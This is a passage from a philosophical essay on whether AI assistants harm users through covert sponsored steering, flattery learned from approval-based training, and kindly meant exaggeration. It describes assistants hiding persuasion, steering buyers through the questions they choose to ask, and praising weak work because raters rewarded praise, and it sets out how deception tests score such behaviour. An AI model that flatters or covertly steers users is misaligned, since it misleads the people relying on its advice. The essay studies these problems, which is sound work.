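The steering gave each user a 0.2% chance of losing 100 dollars, a risk worth 20 cents per person. Counting that risk as a harm in itself, including to the 9,980,000 users who did not overpay, would overstate the total harm. Over ten million users the risk comes to two million dollars, which would bring the total to four million when users lost only two million. Finkelstein's reply about absorption hardly changes this, since it would remove the 20 cents only from the 20,000 who overpaid. David McCarthy's proposal to hold people liable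 for the risks they impose is a better way to recognise the other users' complaint. Handfield and Pisciotta defend this proposal in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* As Rowe notes, McCarthy thinks we can owe people compensation for a risk without having harmed them.

The result is different if the laptops are equally good and cost the same, as in the original case. Then each of the 20,000 buyers whose decision changed loses nothing, so their total loss is zero. Adding up cases can reveal a loss that was too small or too scattered to notice, but it can't create one. Other people may still lose. The rival maker sells 20,000 fewer laptops, and if paying for recommendations works better than improving the product, future buyers will have worse laptops to choose from.

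Some effects of this kind exist only at the level of the group. Benn and Lazar give the example of Amazon's Prime badge, which may help each shopper who follows it while the purchases together drive Amazon's competitors out of business. More seriously, shifting a group of voters by a fraction of a percentage point can decide an election, although hardly any individual's changed vote affects that individual's life. A bad result leaves many people worse off, including those whom nobody influenced, but it would be misleading to say that each changed vote harmed the voter who cast it.

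Small effects can also build up in one person, and this is closer to Parfit's torturers. Suppose an assistant influences 500 of a user's decisions each year, each by the same 0.2 percentage points. On average it changes one decision per user per year. If the effects were independent of each other, the chance that it changed at least one of a given user's decisions would be

1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Benn and Lazar warn against assuming that each viewing of an advertisement is an independent chance to persuade someone. A person who ignored it yesterday will probably ignore it today. If AI assistants influence users in the same way, a minority of persuadable users will make most of the changed decisions, and each of them may lose quite a lot.

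A company whose assistant influences the same user 500 times is responsible for all 500 effects. It cannot excuse itself, as each of Parfit's torturers could, by saying that other people did nearly all the damage.

### Dependence on a company's goodwill

Philip Pettit, a leading defender of the republican tradition in political philosophy, thinks someone can be unfree even when no one interferes with them. A standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. The slave's comfort depends entirely on the master's goodwill, which could end at any time. Pettit calls this domination. One person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices at will, without having to answer for it. Pettit counts manipulation as interference.

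A company that runs an AI assistant could start slanting its advice without telling anyone. Even if it never does, users get honest advice only because the company keeps choosing to give it. Law and competition limit what the company can do, and users can leave, so it has far less power over them than a slave owner has over a slave. But on Pettit's view, users who rely heavily on the assistant are in a worse position than they would be if someone could hold the company to account.

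This argument differs from the argument about risk because it doesn't depend on how likely abuse is. A master who is certain to remain kind still dominates the slave. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who reject the republican view, reply that an unchecked power reduces people's freedom only to the extent that its holder is likely to use it. If they are right, domination is mostly a matter of risk, and the objections to treating risk as harm apply to it too. But most people would think the slave unfree however reliable the master was, which counts against their reply. It is less clear that a reliable laptop adviser makes its users unfree.

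Benn and Lazar also object to unaccountable power, but they start by distinguishing two kinds of criticism. An interactional criticism concerns what one party does to another, such as a company misleading a buyer. A structural criticism concerns the social arrangements that such dealings create, including who ends up with power, knowledge and resources. They argue that complaints about privacy, exploitation and manipulation are each stronger in their structural form.

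Benn and Lazar don't think stochastic manipulation gravely wrongs individuals. Someone might try to manipulate 25 people, with a low chance of success each time, and succeed with one. A failed attempt is not much less wrong than a successful one made at the same odds. So if the one success were as serious a wrong as a manipulation that was almost certain to work, the 24 failures would be nearly as serious too. They find that implausible, and conclude that manipulation wrongs its victim less when it was unlikely to succeed.

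This conclusion may not apply to AI assistants. Benn and Lazar relied on evidence that targeted advertising has little effect on individuals, but in the book experiment described earlier, the chat model nearly tripled the share of readers who chose a sponsored title. By Benn and Lazar's own reasoning, such effective influence wrongs individuals more seriously, so their structural criticism adds to the buyer's personal complaint rather than replacing it.

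Benn and Lazar's structural criticism is that a few companies can influence whole populations without legitimate authority. The companies can measure how well their methods work, while everyone else has to guess. Benn and Lazar compare this to a water supply that only one private company can test for contamination, and that company keeps the results to itself. People who suspect that other citizens are being manipulated become less willing to argue with them in good faith, whether or not the suspicion is correct.

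Benn and Lazar argue that companies can't justify much of this by saying that their users agreed to it, because the users' only real alternative is to stay off the internet. They also think that power over society needs society's approval, which individual users can't give by each accepting the terms of service.

None of this shows that the structure harms any particular user. Benn and Lazar say that individuals have no personal claim to one distribution of power over another, and that living in a free and equal society is good beyond its benefits to each member. Citizens therefore have to make this objection together. Pettit comes closer to a claim about individuals, because he argues that dominated people are themselves less free. That is a harm if this kind of freedom is part of a person's well-being, which a hedonist would deny.

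A natural reply to both arguments is that people depend on experts all the time. Patients rarely understand the evidence behind a prescription, and hardly anyone knows how a search engine ranks its results. Dependence on doctors is acceptable largely because doctors need a licence, patients can sue them, and a second opinion is usually available. This supports the republican view, which objects to dependence only where nobody can hold the stronger party to account.

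Search engines are a weaker example for the reply, because Benn and Lazar include them in their complaint. People have got used to relying on search engines, but that doesn't show the arrangement is a good one. Both comparisons suggest that dependence is a matter of degree. Someone who asks an assistant about a laptop can also read a few reviews, but someone who takes every medical, financial and personal question to the same assistant is much less likely to notice if its advice changes.

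Benn and Lazar admit that the structural argument has a practical difficulty. Many of the remedies need somebody to control what the systems tell people, and that would give more power to the same companies or to governments, which already have a great deal.

### The three arguments applied to the three users

The steered buyer ran a risk, because the assistant might have recommended a worse laptop for the same payment. It didn't, and though the risk gives her a good reason to object to the company's policy, it doesn't show that the policy harmed her. Millions of purchases like hers don't add up to a loss for the buyers either, though the rival maker loses sales. The argument from power fits her case better, since the company could influence her choice without her knowledge and without having to answer for it. But its power over her was slight, because she was only buying a laptop and could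 easily have asked someone else.

One inflated verdict on one story changes very little for the flattered writer. But if he shows the assistant everything he writes for the next five years and it always tells him the work is excellent, he may lose the ability to judge his own writing and come to rely on the assistant's approval. That would harm him on almost any account of harm, though perhaps no single reply would have made a noticeable difference. In the original case he asks about only one story, so the reply is at most a small contribution to a harm that may never happen.

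The frightened smoker also ran a risk of harm that did not occur. In her case, adding up small effects favours the assistant. If the exaggeration made ten million smokers 0.2 percentage points more likely to quit, 20,000 more of them would quit, and many would live longer. Against that, we would have to count the smokers who despaired and those who stopped trusting health advice once they discovered the exaggeration. The argument from power still applies, because a company that decides how frightened millions of people should be, even for their own good, is in much the same position as the kind master. That is a reason to object to the arrangement, but the smoker is healthier because of it, and she depended on the company for only one conversation.

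## Whether a system without intentions can manipulate anyone

The laptop maker intended to influence the steered buyer and paid for it, but perhaps nobody intended to influence the flattered writer. The difference matters because many definitions of manipulation require a manipulator with intentions. Renzo defines a manipulator as someone who intentionally interferes with the way people respond to their reasons. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, describe online manipulation as the use of technology to exploit other people's weaknesses, which makes the technology a tool. On definitions like these, a system without intentions cannot manipulate anyone by itself.

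Requiring a conscious intention for manipulation is too strict even for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example from Kate Manne, in which Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan is plausibly trying to make them feel guilty without consciously intending to. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to aim to get someone to do what you want while being reckless about how you do it. Young children can manipulate their parents this way without an elaborate plan. But Joan and the children do want something, and people disagree about whether an AI system wants anything.

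### How training for approval produces flattery

An assistant can learn to flatter without anyone planning it. Developers commonly train assistants by a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, which works roughly as follows:

1. The developer trains a model on a vast amount of human writing, some of which contains flattery.
2. The model produces several replies to the same request, and people choose the reply they prefer.
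3. The developer uses these choices to train a second model, which gives any reply a score that predicts how much people will like it.
4. The developer adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

Suppose that the raters in step 2 compare honest criticism of a weak story with warm praise for it, and that 60% choose the praise. Some have only skimmed the story, and others sincerely think that encouragement is more helpful. In a common version of the method, the difference d between the two scores is set so that

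share choosing praise = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

With a share of 60%, d is about 0.41. Developers usually also penalise the assistant for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. If β is the weight of that penalty, and training works perfectly, then

odds of praise after training = odds of praise before × e^(d/β)

If praise and criticism were equally likely before training and β is 0.1, training raises the odds of praise to about 58 to 1. The assistant then praises weak stories about 98% of the time, although four in ten raters preferred the criticism. These numbers are invented and real training is messier, but the calculation shows how training can turn a mild preference into near-constant behaviour. The assumption that raters lean towards praise is realistic, since Cheng and colleagues found that users generally prefer flattering answers.

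Neither the raters nor the developer wanted an assistant that flatters almost everyone. The raters gave honest opinions, and the developer wanted people to find the assistant helpful. But the training rewarded approval, and Carroll and colleagues point out that a system trained this way probably has an incentive to win approval by any means available, including manipulation. They suggest the same process may explain why language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong, since a confident tone can persuade raters to approve a false answer.

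Flattery can also arise after this training. A company that tests several versions of its assistant and keeps the one that brings users back most often may select for flattery without reading any replies. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar danger with the recommender systems that choose what people see on social media. Even if each version learns only from short-term results, repeated retraining and adjustment can favour whatever increases profits in the long run.

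### Manipulation without a manipulator's intention

One way to count the flattery as manipulation is to look only at its effects. Nyholm (2022), in *Technological Manipulation and Threats to Meaning in Life*, reports that Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey take this approach to deception. In their view, a technology has in effect deceived people if using it leaves them with false ideas. On this view, the assistant deceived the writer regardless of what was going on inside it.

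If manipulation were simply changing what someone wants without engaging their reason, too many things would count as manipulation. The philosophers Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson give an example in *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a Cardiff University blog post. Daniel, who has been sober for three months, sees a stranger who looks like the ex-partner he used to drink with and is suddenly desperate to get drunk. The stranger's appearance has changed what Daniel wants without engaging his reason, but the stranger hasn't manipulated him.

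Pepp and colleagues still think that manipulation needs no intention. They count a feature or behaviour as manipulative if it tends to influence people by bypassing their rational decision-making, and if it exists partly because of this tendency. The stranger's appearance does not meet the second condition, because its effect on Daniel is not why the stranger looks that way. By contrast, imagine that an engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to show people videos that interest them, and measures interest by viewing time. The algorithm ends up showing extremist videos alongside gun advertisements, because even viewers who are disgusted keep watching. The engineer foresaw none of this, but the algorithm meets both conditions, since it shows those videos partly because they hold people's attention in a way that bypasses their judgement.

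The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites these philosophers for the idea that machines manipulate only in a looser sense than people do. But in the blog post, they deny that talk of machines manipulating people is metaphorical or imprecise, and conclude that algorithms "really can manipulate people".

Their condition improves on the purely effects-based view, but it may still include too much. A baby's cry probably evolved partly because it moves adults to act before they have thought about it, yet few people would say that a newborn manipulates its parents. The condition also fits the flattered writer less well than the Instagram viewers. Assistants praise weak stories because praise pleased the raters, which is the kind of explanation the condition requires. But it isn't obvious that the praise bypassed the writer's reasoning, since he believed a verdict from an adviser he had some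 reason to trust.

### Keeping the requirement of intention

Someone who thinks manipulation requires intention could conclude that AI systems never manipulate anyone. Nyholm compares this position to the slogan that guns don't kill people, people do. He rejects the hard-line version, on which technologies have no agency at all, but thinks the position is partly right. Following Baron, he treats manipulativeness as a vice, and we hold people responsible for their vices. A self-driving car can steer itself to its destination, but it can't act for moral reasons or take the blame for failing to.

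On this view, people at the company manipulated the steered buyer through the assistant, which seems right. But nobody manipulated the Instagram viewers, even though their situation would be the same if an engineer had chosen the videos on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says many readers will probably find this unappealing. A defender can reply that "manipulation" is only a word, and that we can still say the algorithm misled people or damaged their lives, just as we can say a faulty alarm frightened them.

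The position also assumes that AI systems have no intentions, but whether that is true depends on what an intention is. Carroll and colleagues say a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective, which doesn't require consciousness or moral status. One of several proposals they mention for detecting intention is to change the effects of a system's actions and check whether its behaviour adapts. For example, researchers could have an assistant talk to users who plainly enjoy blunt criticism. If it still flattered them, its praise would look like a fixed habit. If it became harsher than the facts justified, it would seem to be pursuing approval by whatever means worked, though it might only be following what it took to be the users' wishes.

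An assistant's written reasoning could provide more direct evidence of intention. If the assistant wrote that praise would keep the writer coming back, that would suggest a plan. The absence of such a statement would prove little, since the written reasoning may leave out what actually produced the reply. There is no agreed test for intention, so a judgement about the writer should not rest on certainty that the assistant had or lacked one.

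Nyholm himself argues that technologies can treat people in a "manipulation-like" way, which shares some features of human manipulation but lacks the responsible agency. His example is a robot designed to appear to love its user, which may deceive the user and play on the user's emotions. He also argues that technologies can belong to teams of humans and machines that manipulate people. The machine may do most of the manipulating, but people design it, monitor it, update it and decide whether to keep using it in pursuit of their goals.

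The idea of a team fits the buyer's case well, because the company's goal of earning money from the maker explains the recommendation. It is less helpful in the writer's case. If the humans in the team wanted only a helpful assistant, flattery was not one of their goals, and we can say only that the assistant did something manipulation-like. That may be accurate, but it leaves open whether the writer has a complaint against anybody.

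Parmer's *Manipulative Design Through Gamification* (2022) extends the idea of human goals by arguing that designers can manipulate people from a distance, through a product that influences them when they use it as intended. A corporation can therefore manipulate customers even if no single employee supervises or fully understands the influence. Parmer focuses mainly on products that borrow features from games, such as the language app Duolingo, which counts the consecutive days on which someone has completed a lesson. He thinks such designs are manipulative when they encourage patterns of reasoning that serve the designers' hidden purposes. An assistant built to recommend whichever laptop earns its developer money would easily qualify, but one that flatters users because of an unnoticed fault in its training would not, since the flattery serves no hidden purpose.

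### Klenk on indifference to reasons

Michael Klenk, a philosopher of technology, defines manipulation by something the manipulator fails to care about. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, sets two conditions for A to act manipulatively towards S:

- A wants S to do, think or feel something, and uses a method m to bring this about.
- A does not care whether m shows S any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

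Manipulation does not require a wish to mislead. Someone who has good reasons for wanting another person to act, and knows that person has good reasons to act too, can still manipulate them by picking a method only because it works. Klenk accepts that parents often do this to small children, and he suspects that it is often permissible.

The 2021 definition still requires someone with an aim. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) replaces the aim with a function, an effect that explains why the influence is there. A website that makes subscriptions hard to cancel has the function of keeping customers locked in, whether or not any particular person planned it. Influence is manipulative if it has such a function and the purpose of revealing reasons does not explain the method. Klenk also renamed the view from "carelessness" to "indifference", because many manipulators choose their methods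 with great care.

Klenk illustrates the view with a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because sound arguments happen to win votes. He thinks this politician is acting manipulatively. If so, the steered buyer has a complaint even if every statement in the recommendation was true, because the payment explains why the assistant made it. The flattered writer has a complaint too, since praise survived training because people liked it, not because it showed them a story's merits. An exaggeration chosen only because it would scare the smoker is also manipulative, even if the motive was kind.

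The indifference view makes it possible to judge an assistant's influence without first settling whether the assistant has a mind. It can also change what designers look for. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, imagines a health assistant that tells users they should be ashamed of the meal they just ordered. A designer who thinks manipulation must be hidden will look for secret influences and may miss this message, which hides nothing. A designer who accepts the indifference view will ask why the system shames people when it could explain what is wrong with the meal.

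The main objection is that almost everything an assistant produces might count as manipulation. Training for approval reinforces both honest explanations and flattery because raters like them, so even correctly explaining a tax form might count. A supporter can reply that raters often like an explanation because it gives them good reasons. Revealing reasons is then part of why the assistant learned to give such explanations, which isn't true of flattery. But this reply works only where raters can recognise good reasons. On difficult subjects, they may approve of both good and bad explanations because they sound confident.

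Klenk himself describes avoiding an overly broad label for generative AI as a key unsolved challenge. He had earlier replied to the charge of breadth that manipulation need not be wrong, so calling many sales pitches manipulative doesn't condemn them all. That reply is consistent, but it makes the label less useful, because we then need a separate reason to object to the flattery.

### Tracing the manipulation to a careless designer

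The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a further option, which places the fault with the designer but doesn't require an intention to manipulate. On this view, an algorithm would be manipulative when, and because, its designer did not take enough care to prevent it from treating users manipulatively. This fits the way people think about other products, since the maker of a heater that catches fire can be at fault without having wanted a fire.

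Defining manipulation by the designer's carelessness, however, has an odd result. Two companies' assistants might give the same story the same false praise, even though one company tested thoroughly for flattery and narrowly missed it while the other never tested for it. Under this definition, only the second company's assistant manipulated its user, although both users read identical words and formed identical beliefs. The companies seem to differ in how much blame they deserve, so the designer's carelessness is more useful for deciding who is at fault than for explaining what happened to the user.

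### Examining the parts separately

Carroll and colleagues examine incentives, intent, covertness and harm one at a time, and find problems with both including intent in a definition of manipulation and leaving it out. Nobody can reliably apply a definition that includes intent, because researchers have not agreed how to measure intent in an AI system. Leaving intent out may mean counting accidents as manipulation. For example, a system still trying out behaviours at random might do something covert and harmful once and never repeat it, and calling that manipulation seems too harsh.

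Incentives are easier to study than intentions, at least in principle. For Carroll and colleagues, a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases the reward it receives in training. Researchers can draw a diagram of what affects what and look for a path from the system's actions, through the user's state of mind, to the reward. For the flattered writer, the path runs from praise to pleasure to a high rating. A system may not act on an incentive, since it may never discover the behaviour, and an untrained system could in theory produce manipulative replies by chance, without any incentive. But Carroll and colleagues expect that much of the manipulation systems learn will come from incentives, which developers can change without deciding what an intention is.

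Researchers who test for deception face the same choice. Most definitions of deception require the deceiver to intend someone to believe something false. Tarsney's test avoids this requirement by using what informed users would endorse as its standard. *ASSERT*, by Fogliato, Palia and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), avoids it by scoring the conversation itself, regardless of what the system was trying to do. It counts a reply as deceptive if the reply makes a significant claim that conflicts with a specified body of information or goes beyond what that information supports.

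One model played the user in 120 scenarios, and a judge model marked each conversation as compliant or not. With GPT-5.5 as both the system under test and the judge, 82% of the conversations passed. When other models judged the same conversations, 80% passed with Opus 4.7 and 95% with Grok 4.3. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had similar totals, but of the 36 conversations flagged by at least one of them, only 10 were flagged by both. Opus 4.7 more often flagged small concessions to a user who kept pushing, while GPT-5.5 more often flagged plain factual errors.

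So removing intent from the definition makes it possible to score deception, but it doesn't produce agreement about where deception begins. A judge that sees only the conversation would also have trouble with the steered buyer, because the recommendation reads like honest advice. The judge could detect the deception only if it were told about the payment.

### Which kinds of complaint need a manipulator

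Someone's interests can be set back without a manipulator. On the comparative account, the harm done by Bradley's boulder, or by flattery that stops a writer from improving, is the same whether it came from a plot, a careless mistake or bad luck. The same is true of the money a buyer loses on an overpriced laptop. Most versions of the view that false belief is itself a harm don't require intention either. People who hold these positions can largely ignore the dispute about intention.

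Two claims about autonomy depend on whether there was an intention behind the influence. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that every act of manipulation does process harm. If so, whether the writer suffered that harm depends on whether the flattery was manipulation. The other claim is that self-government means independence from other people's purposes. If that is right, the buyer lost some of it to the laptop maker, but it is doubtful that the writer lost any, because perhaps nobody had a purpose for him.

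*Manipulation, injustice, and technology* argues that behaving manipulatively and being manipulated need separate accounts. It holds that a person's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it. Technology can make injustices possible, so it can leave people manipulated whatever its own properties are. This account focuses on the user's situation rather than the machine's mind, but it requires us to identify an injustice, which normally involves somebody failing to give people what they are owed.

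Only someone with obligations can wrong another person. We don't usually think programs have obligations, so saying that the assistant wronged the writer is best understood as shorthand for saying that some person or company did.

### Who wronged the buyer and the writer

The buyer's case is fairly simple, because the steering began as a deliberate commercial decision. The company is responsible even though the assistant has no intentions, just as an advertiser is responsible for a printed advertisement. The maker shares the blame if it knew that buyers would mistake the recommendation for impartial advice.

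The developer of a model and the business that offers it to the public are often different companies. If an online shop rents a model from a developer and instructs the model to push a sponsored laptop, the shop is mostly to blame, since it wrote the instruction and kept the money. The developer may still bear some responsibility. It knows, or could easily find out, that its model will follow such instructions, and it could train the model to disclose sponsorship or forbid its customers to hide it.

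The flattery is harder to classify because it was a by-product. A similar case would be a firm that makes bathroom scales and adjusts each new model according to customer reviews. Customers give better reviews to scales that read slightly low, and after several rounds the scales read two kilograms too low. Nobody at the firm decided to lie to customers. But the firm sold the scales as a way to find out one's weight, so it owed customers a reasonable effort to check them. If it never checked, it wronged them through negligence. If it learned of the error and kept selling the scales because they were popular, the error would no longer be accidental.

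Developers are now closer to the firm that has learned of the error. Nearly all the experts Ye and colleagues surveyed regard sycophancy as a significant problem, so a company can hardly claim that it didn't foresee flattery. If it knows that its assistant flatters users and keeps it that way because they enjoy it, its conduct resembles what Baron describes, because it aims to keep users and is reckless about the means. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems even as these become less predictable. Pepp and colleagues likewise think that companies must take precautions before release, whatever individual engineers intended.

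If the developer had taken every reasonable precaution and warned users that its assistant sometimes overpraises, the writer could have suffered a loss without anyone having wronged him. A company that sends out millions of replies a day cannot check each one. It is more reasonable to require the company to measure how often its assistant flatters people, reduce the rate and tell users how often it still does than to require every reply to be accurate. A newspaper that prints a false report after careful checking still owes its readers a correction, but the newspaper, unlike the company, vouches for that particular report.

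A business that builds a service on someone else's model has its own duties. If it advertises honest criticism for writers, it promises more than the provider of a general-purpose assistant does, and it should test whether the model criticises weak stories before charging for the feedback. The developer's failure to remove the model's flattery would not excuse the business, because it chose that model for a task where flattery defeats the purpose.

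## How AI advisers differ from human advisers

People flatter and steer one another all the time. A friend calls a weak story wonderful, and a shop assistant talks up the laptop that earns the best commission. When nothing bad follows, hardly anyone says that the friend or the shop assistant did harm. The parity argument holds that AI systems deserve the same treatment:

1. A friend's flattery or a salesperson's slant does not harm someone who loses nothing by it.
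2. An assistant that has the same effect differs from the friend and the salesperson in no way that matters to harm.
3. So the assistant does not harm its user either.

The argument requires only that we judge the assistant and flattering friends by the same standard, so someone who is sure that the assistant harmed the flattered writer can instead conclude that flattering friends do a little harm too.

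How we judge a slanted assistant also depends on which person we compare it with. We forgive a salesperson's slant because we expect it, but few patients would forgive a doctor who secretly took money from a drug company for each prescription. The buyer who was steered by her assistant was using it as an adviser, so applying the standard we use for human advisers counts against the company.

Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. A difference between AI assistants and human advisers might change how much harm the influence does, what kind of harm it does, or only who is accountable for it.

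### What the adviser has at stake

A friend who overpraises a story may be blamed if the writer sends it to an editor and gets a crushing reply. Fear of that blame keeps most people's flattery within limits. An AI assistant has no friendship or career to lose, whatever we decide about its intentions, and one disappointed writer hardly affects the reputation of the company behind it. Without this restraint, we should expect more bad advice and therefore more harm overall, although a given false verdict on a story does the writer the same harm whether it comes from a friend or an assistant.

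Motives also affect what flattery means to the person who receives it. A friend who overpraises a writer's work usually does so out of affection, and a writer who finds out may still be glad of the affection. An assistant's praise offers no such consolation. But a friend's lie can damage the friendship, and an assistant's flattery can't do that kind of harm to someone who never thought of it as a friend.

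### Whether users can read its motives

Shoppers are skeptical of what salespeople tell them, but an assistant's paid recommendations look the same as its unpaid ones. In one version of their book experiment, Salvi and colleagues told the chat model to hide its attempts to persuade. Only 14.6% of readers reported noticing any bias, and 40.7% chose a sponsored book, about twice the share expected by chance.

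An assistant can even steer a buyer just by choosing which questions to ask. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses simulated shopping to examine an assistant that chooses its questions to suit a sponsor. For example, if the sponsored laptop is unusually light, the assistant might ask how much weight matters to the buyer but never ask about battery life, which she cares about more. She answers truthfully, and the assistant recommends the laptop that best fits her answers. Each step looks reasonable, and a record of the conversation would contain no false statement.

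A good salesperson knows this trick too, but the customer knows that he is a salesperson. Hidden motives therefore increase the harm, because users aren't as skeptical as they would be with a salesperson. If lost autonomy counts as a harm, hidden motives cause that harm too. But the difference between assistants and human advisers is less sharp, since a bank's financial adviser may also earn a commission that clients know nothing about.

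### Who answers for bad advice

*Truthful AI* (2021) points out that companies lie less partly because their employees may be personally liable for lying. Nobody can hold a model liable in that way, so someone else has to be responsible for what it tells people. The paper also argues that high standards of honesty could have fewer drawbacks for AI systems than for people. A model's freedom to tell an occasional lie probably doesn't deserve the protection that a person's may, and automatic checks can cover far more of a model's statements than anyone could check of a person's.

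Even if a human friend and an AI assistant do the same harm, it might be right to hold them to different standards. A sound argument that their harms are equal therefore wouldn't settle what we may demand of each.

When a human adviser uses AI, people still seem to judge the human. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 participants plan a course schedule with an adviser. In some versions, the adviser missed an invalid course and an AI system caught the mistake. Participants trusted the adviser less after a mistake, even though they ended up with a valid schedule, but they didn't trust the AI system more for catching it. Kim and colleagues conclude that people may still hold the human responsible, though they measured trust rather than blame. A user who consults an AI assistant directly has no human adviser to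 hold responsible, but the advice affects them just the same.

### Personal knowledge and constant availability

Friends take years to learn a great deal about us. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people messaged a chatbot for a month, averaging about 160 exchanges each. A model then used the chats to predict how they would answer a standard questionnaire about their values. Its predictions matched their answers moderately well, although it overestimated how much they valued independence and underestimated how much they valued tradition. By the end, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses its apparent understanding of people to mislead them.

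The warning is reasonable, but a system that knows someone's values may not be able to exploit them. Akbulut and colleagues note that research on personalised AI messages is conflicting. One study found that messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while a later one found only small effects. For now, the stronger reason for concern may be that people tell an assistant things they would not tell a shop, and the assistant's owner keeps the record.

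A clearer difference is that an AI adviser is always available, while a friend has to sleep, gets bored, and eventually wants to change the subject. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Situating Vulnerability* that the harm in emotional conversations with AI develops mostly over the course of the relationship, so it can't be found in a single reply. The same sympathetic reply might console one user and deepen another's dependence. Their example is constant validation that teaches a user to see disagreement as a failure of care. A human flatterer could have the same effect, but few people have the time to give someone that much validation.

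The more hours an assistant spends influencing a user, the more its small effects add up to ordinary harm. Long use can also cause a different kind of harm if the assistant replaces other people in the user's life. Yet Xu and colleagues also report that companion systems have supported isolated users and, in some documented cases, eased suicidal thoughts among students who had nobody else to talk to. These students benefited because the assistant was available in the middle of the night.

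### One model advising millions

Human advisers make different mistakes from one another. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025) cites research on Canadian households which found that an adviser's own characteristics, such as how the adviser preferred to invest, explained more of the differences between clients' portfolios than the clients' age or risk tolerance did. This can hurt a client whose adviser has unusual preferences, but those preferences vary between advisers, so the whole country doesn't make the same mistake.

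Suppose a million savers consult 1,000 human advisers, each with 1,000 clients and an independent 5% chance of recommending a bad pension to all of them. About 50,000 savers will get bad advice. If all the savers instead consult one AI model with the same 5% chance of error, the expected number is still 50,000, but there is a 95% chance that nobody gets bad advice and a 5% chance that all million do.

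So correlation alone does not increase the expected harm, but it does when one person's mistake makes another's more costly, as when a million savers try to sell the same failing fund at once. Correlation also makes second opinions less useful. Two independent human advisers would both recommend the bad pension only 0.25% of the time, but the same model would probably give the same answer if asked again.

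The example exaggerates the contrast, because human advisers read the same textbooks and follow the same fashions, and savers can choose between several models. Once the developer finds a shared error, a single correction also protects everyone, while 1,000 human advisers would each have to change their minds.

### Where the assistant is the better adviser

Several differences favour AI. A user can ask an assistant to explain a mortgage ten times in a row, but few people would ask that of a friend. An assistant can also answer questions about rashes, employment law and laptops, and few friends know about all of these. Professional advice is expensive. According to Feng and colleagues, Canadian portfolios managed with an adviser cost about 2.5% a year, roughly 1.5 percentage points more than comparable funds. The difference is about 1,500 dollars a year on savings of 100,000 dollars.

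The most important advantage of an AI adviser is that it earns no commission unless somebody builds one in. Feng and colleagues describe bank managers who recommend deposits that pay the manager well but suit the client badly, and insurance agents who exaggerate what a policy covers. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) found that, as of May 2026, the advertising documented by the main platforms was mostly cautious. ChatGPT, for example, labels its advertisements and shows them below its answers. The secret payment in the buyer's case goes well beyond these documented practices.

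But a company whose AI adviser earns no commission can later introduce one. Feng and colleagues warn that automated investment services, which many people adopted to avoid commissions, often favour funds run by the institution that offers the service. Clients may find this bias harder to spot than a salesperson's enthusiasm.

These advantages reduce the total harm that bad advice does, and they may outweigh the problems described above for people who would otherwise have no adviser. They don't excuse a slanted recommendation, because the assistant could have been just as patient and knowledgeable without the slant.

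### AI and human persuaders compared

If AI systems are more persuasive than people, the parity argument is even weaker, because the same slant would have a larger effect when it came from an AI. The evidence has changed quickly. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled earlier studies and found no consistent difference between AI and human persuaders. Results varied widely with the setting, and conversations were more persuasive than single messages.

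Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid quiz takers for correct answers to ten questions with two options each. Some quiz takers worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model. For each question, the researchers secretly told the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for. Quiz takers followed the model 67.5% of the time and the humans 59.9% of the time. The table gives the percentage of questions they answered correctly.

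| Adviser | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2 | 70.2 |
| Human | 78.0 | 62.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4 | 55.1 |

The model was better than people at helping and better at misleading. Replacing a human adviser with the model raised accuracy by 4.4 points when the advice was honest and lowered it by 7.3 points when it was not. If a share h of all advice is honest, the average effect of the replacement is

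4.4h − 7.3(1 − h)

which is positive only if h is above about 62%. That figure applies to one quiz and one model, but it shows why persuasiveness alone doesn't tell us whether users are worse off.

The model's lead over human persuaders also shrank by roughly one point with each question, from about 13 points at the start. After quiz takers had confidently rejected one of its wrong answers, they complied with it 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. There was no similar drop for human persuaders. So users can penalise an unreliable assistant even though it has no career to lose, but only if they notice its errors. In a follow-up, another model, DeepSeek v3, had no significant overall advantage over humans.

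*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence, from four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did, 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, and 5.6 points more than the best performers from a persuasion tournament did. They also beat elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had picked the topics and been paid to prepare. After eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind.

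The AI's lead over the debaters disappeared when the researchers made its replies roughly as short and slow as theirs. Normally the AI answered almost at once with around 300 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write about 54. The restriction also reduced the number of checkable claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

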